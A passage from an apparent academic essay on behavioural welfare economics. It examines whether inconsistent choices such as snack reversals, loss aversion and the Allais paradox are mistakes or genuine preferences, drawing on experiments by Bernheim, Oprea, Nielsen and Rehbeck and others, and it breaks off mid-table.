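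Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, produced a conflict of this kind with snacks. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a choice of free snack to be delivered in a week, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. A week later the researchers claimed not to know what anyone had chosen and let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had asked for fruit, about 70 now took an unhealthy snack. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

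Failure to foresee hunger cannot explain all of the switching. The researchers timed their visits so that some people had just had lunch both times. In that group, 62 percent of those who had asked for fruit switched, although they could have predicted their appetite from how they felt when they asked.

The case for trusting the early choice, often called the long-run view, is that people plan best when temptation is some way off. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, describes a version in which only choices made after reasoned deliberation are good evidence of welfare. If immediate food makes people impulsive and distance helps them think, the apple is better for the chooser by her own standards. The early chooser also gives equal weight to all the dates that matter. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, fruit gives 25 units of enjoyment at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy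 snack gives 100 each time. A person who gives half weight to any enjoyment that is not immediate prefers the fruit in advance, by 112.5 to 100, and the snack on the day, by 150 to 125. She gets 225 units in total if she follows her plan, compared with 200 if she changes her mind.

But adding up the units this way already gives both dates equal weight, which the person with the snack in front of her does not do. It also doesn't help that she would have preferred fruit on every day of the preceding week, because counting days doesn't decide which preference is right, and she does the eating on the last day.

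Choices made in advance can be mistaken too. Among people choosing a snack to receive just after lunch a week later, 44 percent of those who were hungry when they chose asked for something unhealthy, compared with 26 percent of those who had just eaten. Their hunger on the afternoon they chose did not affect what they would enjoy then.

Read and van Leeuwen give both sides some support. They first say that the preferences that should matter are those a person will have when the consequences arrive, which favours the late chooser. Later they suggest that advance choosers may have been imposing their "better judgment" on themselves. They compare such people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, expecting their future selves to show self-control that they will not exercise now. Someone who does this is not obviously wiser than the person who later breaks the promise.

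Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she chooses an apple in advance and a Snickers bar on the day, they leave open which is better for her. As Ferreira explains, they think choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, so an early choice has no more authority than a late one. They would set a choice aside if there was evidence that the person had processed information badly, but someone choosing between an apple and a Snickers bar is not obviously misinformed about either.

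This caution means the criterion often gives no answer. Ferreira notes the complaint that it becomes less informative as researchers observe more choices, because a single reversal makes two options incomparable. Still, using it doesn't require assuming that the healthier choice reflects the person's real preference.

### Money pumps

A common argument against inconsistent preferences is that they can cost a person money. Suppose Herb prefers Volkswagen shares to Fiat shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Fiat to Renault. He owns Fiat shares, and a dealer offers to swap them for Volkswagen shares if he pays one euro. Herb accepts. He then pays a second euro to swap Volkswagen for Renault, and a third to swap Renault for Fiat. He now has the shares he started with and three euros less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

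Philosophers call this a money pump, an idea that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes put forward in 1955. The dealer knows nothing that Herb doesn't know, so Herb's preferences seem to be at fault. This criticism also seems to need no outside standard, since Herb wanted to make money.

However, paying to end up where one started is not always a loss. People do it whenever they ride a merry-go-round. If Herb enjoyed trading in circles, three euros might be a reasonable price. The money pump shows that he is worse off only if he cares about the money and not about the trading. An economist could ask him, but if he says he enjoys the trading and she still calls it a waste, she is relying on her own view of what is worth paying for.

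Money-pump arguments also depend on which options we treat as the same. Maurice would pay to exchange mountaineering for Rome and Rome for home. If someone then offered him mountaineering, staying at home would become cowardly, and he would pay again to leave. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the dealer has made staying at home worse and then charged him to leave. Filipović replies that the dealer has used no trick or private knowledge. If money pumps are meant to show why transitivity is useful, they should show that it protects people from trades like these. Maurice's preferences are transitive once we distinguish staying at home from staying at home after refusing mountaineering, yet they do not protect him. The argument works only if outcomes are things people can trade, such as shares and trips, and when outcomes are described that way, Maurice's reasonable preferences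 form a cycle.

There is also little sign that money pumps are a practical danger. Filipović cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig of more than 100 studies in which people violated the axioms of rational choice. The review found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped.

A money pump could exploit someone who changes her mind about snacks. A week ahead, she might pay ten cents to have fruit instead of chocolate, then pay another ten on the day to change back. She ends up with chocolate that she could have had for free. She wasted the twenty cents whether we judge by her earlier or her later preference, but this doesn't show whether she should have stuck with the fruit or chosen chocolate from the beginning.

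In the simple model of status-quo attachment, a person gives a bonus to the option she already has. The bonus only discourages switching, so she switches only to something she values more even without it. She can therefore never trade her way back to the start, and no dealer can take her money by leading her around in a circle. Yet she can choose differently from the same two options depending on which one she already has, which an economist could also call inconsistent. Whether status-quo attachment is inconsistent depends on which kind of consistency we mean.

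### Consistent choices that look wrong, and inconsistent ones that don't

A person could halve the weight she gives to enjoyment and pain for each week of delay, and give no extra weight to the present beyond that. She would take 100 units of enjoyment now over 120 next week, and she would make the same choice if both were a year further off. Her plans would never reverse as the date approached. But after ten weeks the weight falls to 1/1,024, so she would accept 1,000 units of pain ten weeks from now to avoid one unit today.

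Her choices are consistent, yet she seems to treat herself much worse than someone who sometimes eats chocolate after planning to eat fruit. A defender of consistency could say that inconsistency is only one kind of error and that hers is another, but would then need a separate standard to explain her error, such as the view that timing alone should not affect what people prefer.

A loss-averse person whose reference point never moves can weigh losses twice as heavily as equal gains and still rank all her options consistently. Consistency alone therefore gives no reason to call her refusal of a favourable bet a mistake.

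Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that people can choose inconsistently without making a mistake. Someone choosing a snack wants it to be tasty, healthy and cheap. These desires are vague and different in kind, so there may be no uniquely correct way to weigh them against each other. If she takes whichever good snack is at eye level, its position may have determined a choice that her desires left open. Thoma gives the example of someone who puts skim milk in her coffee on some days and full-fat milk on others, depending on the machine's default setting or a passing reminder about health.

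Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chocolate bar scores 8 for taste and 2 for health, and a banana scores 3 and 7. If taste gets 60 percent of the weight, the bar wins by 5.6 to 4.6. If taste gets 40 percent, the banana wins by 5.4 to 4.4. If the chooser's desires are compatible with either weighting, neither choice goes against them. A liquorice stick that scores 2 and 1 would lose to both under any weighting, so choosing it would be a mistake by the standard of her own desires, unless she wanted something else from it. This is why Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which follows people's choices where they are stable and accepts that there may be no answer where they are not.

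Thoma cautions that even if several weightings are permissible, this does not show that it is rational to move between them. Perhaps a rational person should pick one arbitrarily and stick to it, if only to avoid money pumps. But even then, an economist could not know which one she would have picked. If the economist chose one for her and corrected her whenever she departed from it, he would be giving her desires a precision they don't have, and might overrule choices that were not against her interests.

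Thoma's argument seems strongest for small choices, such as between snacks or kinds of milk. It is less convincing for the epidemic. Few people would say that their concern for the victims left the decision about the gamble open until they heard the word "die".

### Letting the chooser decide what is the same

Consistency can still be defended as a purely formal standard if the chooser, rather than the economist, decides which options are the same. Mamou argues that decision theory has always worked this way. Its description of an outcome is supposed to include everything that matters to the person. If cowardice matters to Maurice, the description includes it, whether or not anyone else thinks it should. Once the description is complete, any remaining cycle in the person's preferences can't be explained away by redescribing the options, so it is a real inconsistency.

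According to Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, "upon reflection", regard them as descriptions of the same problem. Framing effects violate this principle. For example, a student might answer differently when told that 200 of 600 people will be saved than when told that 400 will die. If she agrees that the two descriptions are equivalent and that the wording doesn't matter to her, she cannot defend giving different answers. An economist who points this out is reporting her standard rather than applying his own.

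One of their experiments shows how well this can work. They asked each of 150 people to make two decisions at the same time. In one, most people preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of $1,000. In the other, most preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three percent chose both of these options, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the other two options, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the second.

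The second combination is $10 better whatever happens, so there is no doubt about which choice is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman report that people are very surprised to learn what they have done. The principle these people violated is that one should never take an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none. Tversky and Kahneman consider it more secure than transitivity. To call the choice an error, an economist need only add that these people wanted more money, which they would happily confirm.

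The method is less useful when the chooser insists on a difference. Herb says that it matters to him what is listed next to Fiat, so the difference becomes part of each option's description and his preferences no longer form a circle. The philosopher James Dreier proposed also asking such people about choices they could never actually face. If Maurice would not prefer staying at home, without the cowardice, to mountaineering, his explanation fails. But Filipović points out that Herb could pass this test too, by saying that he prefers Fiat-listed-with-Renault to Volkswagen. In general, a person's reason for ranking an option differently in two places is also a reason for calling it two options, so this standard rules out very little unless someone judges that a reason like Herb's is a bad one.

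The three patterns are closer to Herb's case than to the $10 mistake. A person can say that chocolate in her hand is different from chocolate next week, that losing 100 is different from failing to win 100, or that her own office is different from an identical one across the street. The preference model describes her options in this finer detail. If she means what she says, a formal standard gives no ground for calling her choice a bias. If she agrees that the options are the same, her choices conflict by her own standard, and an economist can report that as a fact. Calling the conflict an error requires also claiming that she ought to resolve it, and a person who likes skim milk on some days and full-fat on others may see no reason to.

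## False beliefs, misunderstanding and mispredicted happiness

If one of two conflicting choices rests on a false belief, we can identify it as the mistake, which we could not do from the conflict alone. Suppose Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box. If she had looked again, she would have taken the red one. Someone choosing for her can tell that the red box is better without having any opinion about fruit, as long as they know what the boxes contain, what she thought they contained and what she would have picked had she known.

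Bernheim used the example in 2016 to explain what a mistake is. If he is right, a choice is a mistake when it rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences, and economists can find such mistakes by investigating people's beliefs.

### Defining a mistake without mentioning preferences

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences. But they also infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes, so the definition is circular. Bernheim replaces it with two conditions:

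- The chooser's understanding of the options and their outcomes conflicts with the information available to her. He calls this "characterization failure".
- There is another option that she would choose over the one she took in a setting where she did not have this misunderstanding.

The second condition is there because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears more than apples, the yellow box would have been better for her. The first condition refers to available information, so it does not cover bad luck. If someone had secretly swapped the fruit after she looked, she might have ended up with the wrong box without making a mistake.

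Bernheim's main example is American pedestrians in Britain, who are sometimes injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Hardly anyone would say that they enjoy looking left or want to be hit. To show that this is a mistake without assuming the pedestrian's goals or relying on how stupid the behavior looks, Bernheim looks for evidence of what the pedestrian believed and of what he does when he sees the traffic. If someone pulls him back, he may say, "I thought it was safe to cross." On other occasions, when he looks both ways and sees a bus, he waits.

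If Norma says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified a false belief. Regret alone would not show that she had one, since she may feel differently after opening the yellow box.

The test can also work when nobody knows exactly what the person believed. Bernheim describes a study of financial education he did with Ambuehl and Lusardi, which compares investments that are worth the same but described differently. For example, one asset is $10 that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 in 15 days. The two are equivalent because 10 × 1.06^15 is about 24. Suppose Norman would pay at most $15 for the first and $18 for the second. The gap does not show which price is wrong, since the two descriptions might just lead him to think about different things. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, we have a reason to disregard the $15 and keep the $18. If he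 then turns down the first asset at $16, he loses $2, because the asset is worth $18 to him.

By this standard, the lessons did not help. People learned a lot about compound interest, and their valuations moved in the direction that would correct the usual underestimation of it. But they were responding to the course's motivational parts, not its explanations, so they changed their valuations indiscriminately and were no better off overall. Someone who believed that people should save more might have called the course a success.

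### When the chooser understands everything

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, about things a person wants for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means of getting them. If Norma wants fruit for its own sake, her judgment about apples and pears is direct and her judgment about the boxes is indirect. A false belief can make an indirect judgment wrong. Bernheim argues that economic research has never shown a direct judgment to be wrong. When economists say that people like something too much, they are either talking about means or disagreeing with those people about what makes a good life.

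Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, separate three kinds of mistake. People can misunderstand their options, fail to find the option that best serves their objectives, or pursue the wrong objectives. The third is easy to define, as acting on an objective v when one's real objective is u, but it is hard to say what evidence could prove it. Suppose a researcher claims that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. The researcher might show that drinkers care about their health but don't think about it, that they underestimate the risks, or that they don't realise how illness would affect their lives, but these are all misunderstandings rather than wrong objectives. If someone knows the facts and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researcher has no remaining mistake to point to.

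None of the three patterns requires a misunderstanding. A thirsty person who takes a small glass of juice now can know exactly how much she would get by waiting five minutes. Someone who refuses to risk 100 for an even chance of 150 can know the odds, and a tenant who stays in an older office may have inspected the newer one. When people understand their options this well, Bernheim's test gives no reason to call their choices errors.

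Passing a test for mistakes does not show that a choice is a preference, because the choice may still have a fault that the test was not designed to find. Bernheim and colleagues use such tests only to rule choices out as a guide to welfare. Someone must therefore decide how to treat choices that nobody has shown to be mistaken. Bernheim and colleagues appeal to classical liberalism, which demands strong evidence before anyone overrules a free choice. A person who worries more about leaving people to suffer from their mistakes might demand less. This disagreement is about values, and it affects every case of the three patterns in which the chooser seems well informed.

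### Loss aversion with nothing to lose

A person can understand the rules of a gamble and still be unable to work out what it is worth. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether this difficulty could explain loss aversion and other well-known attitudes to risk.

Participants saw sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. When the set was a lottery, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. When it was a "deterministic mirror", as Oprea calls it, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Valuing the two takes much the same arithmetic, but the mirror has no risk. Anyone who values the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is making a mistake about money.

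To measure loss aversion, Oprea put a loss of $10 or $15 in half of the boxes and a gain in the other half. He raised the gain in steps of $2 to find the point at which a participant preferred the boxes to getting nothing. With a loss of $10 and a gain of $14, the lottery has an even chance of losing $10, so a loss-averse person may well refuse it. The mirror pays ½ × 14 − ½ × 10 = $2 for certain, so refusing it can't be a way of avoiding a loss.

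The study had 673 participants. In the main experiment, 184 of them each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The others took part in an earlier run or in variations, such as one with easier arithmetic and one with university students, more training and higher stakes. Oprea found apparent loss aversion in the mirrors as well as the lotteries. Participants also overvalued sets with a few $25 boxes and undervalued sets with many, about as strongly without risk as with it. Those who showed these patterns most with lotteries tended to show them most with mirrors. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, and that economists should not treat them as tastes when they assess welfare.

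Critics replied that many participants may not have understood the mirrors. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn made this objection on the blog Data Colada, based on work with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error in the training questions. When these participants were excluded, the median participant no longer showed the pattern in the mirrors. Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the remaining quarter still showed the pattern on average, and that the median was a poor summary of their answers.

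Both could be right about the numbers. If six people in ten value the $22.50 mirror correctly and the other four value it at $15, the median is $22.50 but the mean is $19.50. Complexity would then explain the behaviour of a minority, and most people's caution about lotteries would need another explanation.

Data Colada also complained that Oprea had not explained how complexity would produce these particular patterns, which are described by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of risky choice. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour. The dispute is therefore partly about whether that description tells us what people want.

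Bernheim and colleagues looked more closely at the misunderstanding by studying people's reluctance to take small gambles, which is related to loss aversion but distinct from it. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The riskless version offered a choice between a plainly stated sum and a formula for another sum. The sure sum was worth $1 more than the alternative in about half of the tasks and $1 less in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average payment would choose it about half the time. Before choosing, some participants filled in a table of what each option would pay, while others did so only after making all their choices.

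| When participants described the options | Chose the sure sum over a gamble | Chose the plain sum over a formula |
|---|---|---|
| After all the choices | 76% | 64% |
| Before each choice | 74% | 55% |

Having participants describe the options first removed most of the pattern from the riskless tasks but hardly affected the gambles. Among these participants, those who mistook a riskless task for a gamble chose the plain sum 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for everyone else. In another experiment, with 1,200 people and tasks displayed much as Oprea had displayed them, extra reminders that there was no risk reduced the share of plain-sum choices from 60 to 53 percent. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the resemblance arises mainly because people mistake the riskless tasks for gambles. If so, people's errors in the riskless tasks don't show that they make errors when gambling.

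People who understood the gambles were also cautious about them. Participants chose the sure sum 75 percent of the time when they had described the gamble correctly and 67 percent when they hadn't. But the descriptions were an imperfect test of understanding, because in the riskless tasks, where there was a right answer, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described the task correctly. It is still plausible that difficulty explains some apparent loss aversion, though probably less than Oprea's results first suggested.

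### Delayed rewards and noisy answers

Enke, Graeber and Oprea make a similar argument about delayed payments. They conclude, according to Bernheim and colleagues, that hyperbolic discounting in experiments with money is a mistake, partly because people who show it tend to have little confidence in their choices.

But low confidence is hard to interpret. In the gambling experiment, participants who were less than 50 percent confident chose the sure sum 43 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the others. If low confidence were a sign of error, the mistake would be taking the gamble. Bernheim and colleagues then asked another 600 people why they were not fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reasons included the chance that the chosen option would turn out badly. The top-rated reasons included something that suggested a poor decision, such as not understanding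 the options, for only 22 percent. A person can also be unsure about taking money now because she doesn't know what she will need next month. Bernheim and colleagues did not test choices about delay, so this is a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, which makes it harder to apply the second condition in Bernheim's definition. If Norman changes his choice after someone corrects a misunderstanding, the correction may have caused the change, or he may have changed his answer anyway.

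In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show how much inconsistency can come from wavering. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose a safer gamble over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with a stable preference can show this pattern, though many researchers have concluded from it that people have no stable preference between the two. Suppose she prefers the safer gamble and chooses it nine times out of ten. If she finds pricing harder, her prices might favour it only six times out of ten. She will then often seem to reverse her preference.

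O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of the results from 747 experiments were compatible with stable preferences and random noise. But when they used data on the same people's choices and prices, and assumed that both preferences and noise followed a bell curve, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of data. The choices were more cautious than the prices in only about half. They note that a rejection could also mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

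Noise is therefore a third possible explanation for an odd choice, besides bias and preference. But a random departure counts as an error only if the person has a stable preference to depart from, and the evidence on whether people have such preferences is mixed.

### How people feel and what they choose

If people choose things for the feelings they bring, a wrong forecast of those feelings is a false belief about consequences. Someone might buy a house far from work because she expects to get used to the drive, and then hate it for years. Loss aversion could come from the same kind of error. If losing 100 hurts much less than people expect, some may be turning down good bets because of a bad forecast.

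Daniel Kahneman used the term "experienced utility" for how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment, and proposed judging choices by adding up these feelings. Researchers can measure them by messaging people's phones during the day to ask how they feel.

Bernheim doubts that happiness ratings can be taken at face value. In pilot surveys, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such ratings were common when people described their past. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as anyone else. Yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that their idea of a normal day has changed, so that they now give the same rating to a worse feeling. Researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether this has happened or whether people's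 happiness has really recovered.

Even perfect measurements of each moment would have to be combined into an overall judgment. Suppose a medical procedure causes pain of 8 for ten minutes, and the doctor can add five minutes at a pain of 4. The longer procedure causes 100 units of pain in total instead of 80, but because it ends more gently, a patient might remember it as less bad and choose it next time. If she wrongly believes that it involved less pain, she has made a factual mistake. However, she might see the minute-by-minute record and still prefer the procedure that leaves the better memory. Calling that preference wrong assumes that the pain matters more than the memory, which the record can't establish.

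The same problem arises with present bias. Perfect measurements would provide u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on, but not the weight each should have in the person's welfare. Bernheim points out that this weighting is an intellectual judgment, not another sensation someone could report. The measurements therefore cannot determine whether β belongs in the sum.

Kahneman himself came to think that lives should be judged by what people want for them as well as by momentary feelings. People often want things other than pleasant feelings. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. Bernheim would still use happiness data, but as evidence of what people would choose if they could foresee the results. If long commutes make people miserable, researchers would still need to find out whether those people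 would have bought a different house had they known.

### What brain data could add

Brain data can sometimes provide evidence of a false forecast. Bernheim's example is addiction, which he studied with Rangel. The mesolimbic dopamine system, a network in the brain, learns how strongly cues predict rewards. Addictive substances exaggerate this learned connection, so the system forecasts a larger reward from the drug than the person gets. This claim can be checked by comparing the forecast with the reward, whereas the claim that a circuit behind present bias is malfunctioning has no such factual standard. Bernheim warns that the evidence is specific to addiction and does not justify treating every change of plan as a mistake.

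Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out what such evidence can and can't do. In one model, a person acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

λ · (long-run utility) + (1 − λ) · (short-run utility)

The weight on the long-run score, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and may fall when the person sees something tempting. The short-run score gets the remaining weight, 1 − λ. Suppose refusing a cigarette scores 10 in the long run and 2 in the short run, while smoking it scores 4 in the long run and 9 in the short run. With λ at 0.7, refusing has the higher weighted score, 7.6 against 5.5. If the sight of the packet lowers λ to 0.3, smoking has the higher score, 7.5 against 4.4.

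If another model predicts the same choices but different brain activity, brain measurements could help show which model is correct. The measurements could also show when λ falls, which people may find hard to report afterwards. But Zhu argues that no data about choices or brains can determine which utility measures the person's welfare. Someone who calls the cigarette a mistake because λ was low has assumed that the long-run utility measures welfare.

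### Which false beliefs matter

Everyone has some false beliefs when making a choice, and most of them don't affect what the person chooses. For example, someone who turns down a coin toss may be wrong about what metal the coin is made of. Under Bernheim's second condition, a false belief is relevant if the person would choose differently without it. This seems to separate relevant beliefs from the others without a value judgment, because whether a belief changes a choice is a question about cause and effect.

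To draw a conclusion about welfare from this, Bernheim needs the premise that correctly informed people are the best judges of their own well-being. He argues that people's lives are their own and that nobody else can observe how they feel. As with the miser's standards, this premise is a value judgment, though few people would object to it in Norma's case.

It can also be hard to tell whether a belief affected a choice. Bernheim and colleagues note that telling people the average payment from a gamble may change their choice only because they think the experimenter wants them to use it. If their choice stays the same, they may not care about the average, or they may already have taken it into account. Someone who has never worked out the average is missing something important if she wants to maximise her winnings, but not if she only cares about the worst outcome. What people care about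 and why they chose as they did are still facts about them, even if those facts are hard to discover.

A value judgment is harder to avoid when people disagree about what counts as part of an option. Suppose a tenant thinks her office is better than an identical one across the street. Her belief is false only if the fact that the office is hers is not part of what she is choosing. Bernheim recommends assuming that people do not care about the circumstances in which they choose, except where these affect what they get. Without this assumption, a planner could not use Norman's lunch orders to work out what to order for him, because Norman might care about ordering for himself. This is a good practical reason to make the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true of Norman or the tenant.

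People can also know a fact without thinking about it. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the price on the shelf includes tax than when the shop adds the tax at the till. Shoppers surveyed as they left the shop knew about the tax, so this difference does not by itself show that they make mistakes when the label leaves it out. Bernheim suggests that a label including tax may instead make them think about giving money to the government, which could change how they weigh the purchase without correcting any misunderstanding. Showing a mistake would require evidence that they did not think of the tax when choosing.

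The pedestrian also knew the relevant fact, that traffic in Britain comes from the right, but did not think of it in time. If this counts as a misunderstanding, so might some cases of present bias. The person who takes the small glass of juice knows that she will still be thirsty in five minutes, but she may not picture that thirst clearly, and she might wait if she imagined it as vividly as she feels her present thirst. But saying that she ought to imagine it that vividly is close to saying that both moments should count equally, and someone who defends β as part of her welfare denies that. In her case, calling a fact "relevant" or a person "properly aware" involves a value judgment. The pedestrian's case is easier, because he would have stayed on the pavement if he had thought about the bus at all.

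## What choosers say after reflection

Anyone who says that a chooser was not "properly aware" of something has to say how much awareness is enough. An economist could avoid making that judgment by showing the chooser her choice, explaining what seems to be wrong with it and asking whether she would take it back. If she would, the choice was an error by her own account; otherwise, it was a preference.

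### Savage's change of mind

The most famous person to take back a choice in this way is the statistician Leonard Savage. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, he presented a set of axioms, or basic rules, for rational choice under uncertainty. Anyone who follows them obeys expected utility theory, which scores a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. During a lunch break, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reproduce the version that Savage later published, with amounts worth about ten times as much in 2020:

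| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No set of utilities is consistent with both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of a, and winning $2,500,000 a utility of b. Preferring Gamble 1 means a > 0.10b + 0.89a, or 0.11a > 0.10b. Preferring Gamble 4 means 0.10b > 0.11a.

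Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In both choices, which gamble he picked makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, so he considered only the first 11 tickets. For those tickets, both choices offer either $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He was relying on what he called the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer one option if some event happens, and wouldn't mind which you had if it doesn't, you should prefer that option now.

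Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers. But it is hard to say what the error was. Dietrich and his co-authors point out that Allais had stated every amount and probability, and that nothing suggests Savage misread them, reasoned badly or lacked self-control. The description had changed, though. The list of probabilities makes a 10 percent chance look much like an 11 percent chance, while the table of tickets draws attention to ticket 1, which pays $500,000 under one gamble and nothing under the other.

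Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, because another $93.85 seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Savage thought the second view was right, but he didn't explain why. One could also say that the man is too stingy when he thinks about the radio by itself.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage trusted his new preference because he approved of the description that produced it. His approval is understandable, since the description was a table like those he had used to build his theory. Someone else could follow the same steps, notice that her old and new preferences conflict, and drop the new one.

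### Arguments on both sides

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would revise their answers as Savage had. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 29 people considered Allais's choices as hypothetical questions. Seventeen of them (59%) answered as Savage first had, then read a case for the sure-thing principle that the researchers attributed to a fictional Dr S. The other 12 had chosen the less risky gamble both times, as the principle allows, and they read a defence of the Allais answers by a fictional Dr A. Everyone could then answer again. Most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S.

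The sample was too small to conclude much from the difference between the doctors. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments confirmed the main finding that people often keep choices that violate the principle after hearing the case against them.

If Slovic and Tversky had presented only Dr S's argument, and not Dr A's, everyone who changed an answer would have seemed to be correcting an error. But some people will also give up answers that Savage considered correct, so a change of mind after hearing one argument doesn't show that the first answer was wrong.

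### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to do without an outside authority. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If a person selected a rule, it would determine her choices between gambles for real money. For example, if she selected transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, she would get A over C. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give her C over A. About 85 percent of people selected each rule, and about 10 percent selected each opposite.

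Everyone then made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had picked these choices because people often break the rules when making them. Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, each person saw her selected rules beside the choices that broke them. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

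| Rule (number of violations) | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules (468) | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice (63) | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity (41) | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Someone who picks one gamble over another should always do so (52) | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Replacing a part that two gambles share shouldn't change the choice (22) | 41% | 0% | 55% |
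| Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change the choice (96) | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| A gamble with better chances of winning more should win (194) | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| The opposite rules (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% |

(In the remaining cases, people made changes that didn't fit any of these descriptions, such as new choices that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a sensible rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take the original choices to be mistakes, because people had more information when they revised them. This is good evidence for transitivity, but weaker evidence for the rules people break when choosing between Allais's gambles. The rule about shared parts is the closest to Savage's, since Savage's two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. The study recorded only 22 violations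 of that rule. For the related rule about mixing, people changed their choices in only about a third of cases.

The results for the opposite rules are also a reason for caution. In a fifth of conflicts with these rules, people changed their choices to fit a rule that makes little sense. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on the rule about mixing and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, whether it was the sensible rule or its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the lack of a difference to online participants paying less attention. If so, many of these revisions are weak evidence of what people really wanted. People who did badly on trick questions designed to measure reflection were also more likely to change their choices to fit the sensible rule. Those who did well were about equally likely to change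 their choices or drop the rule.

Two later papers reach less favourable conclusions about the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and repeated the experiment on the rule about unchosen options with 451 people. They found that people regard violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but saw no evidence of this for the other four rules. They suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken a more complicated rule, even after someone points it out.

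Herweg and colleagues thought that the absurd opposites might have made the sensible rules look better than they are, so they left the opposites out. They also let everyone revise, including people who had rejected a rule at the start, and picked gambles where someone might have a reason to break the rules. One pair looked like this:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
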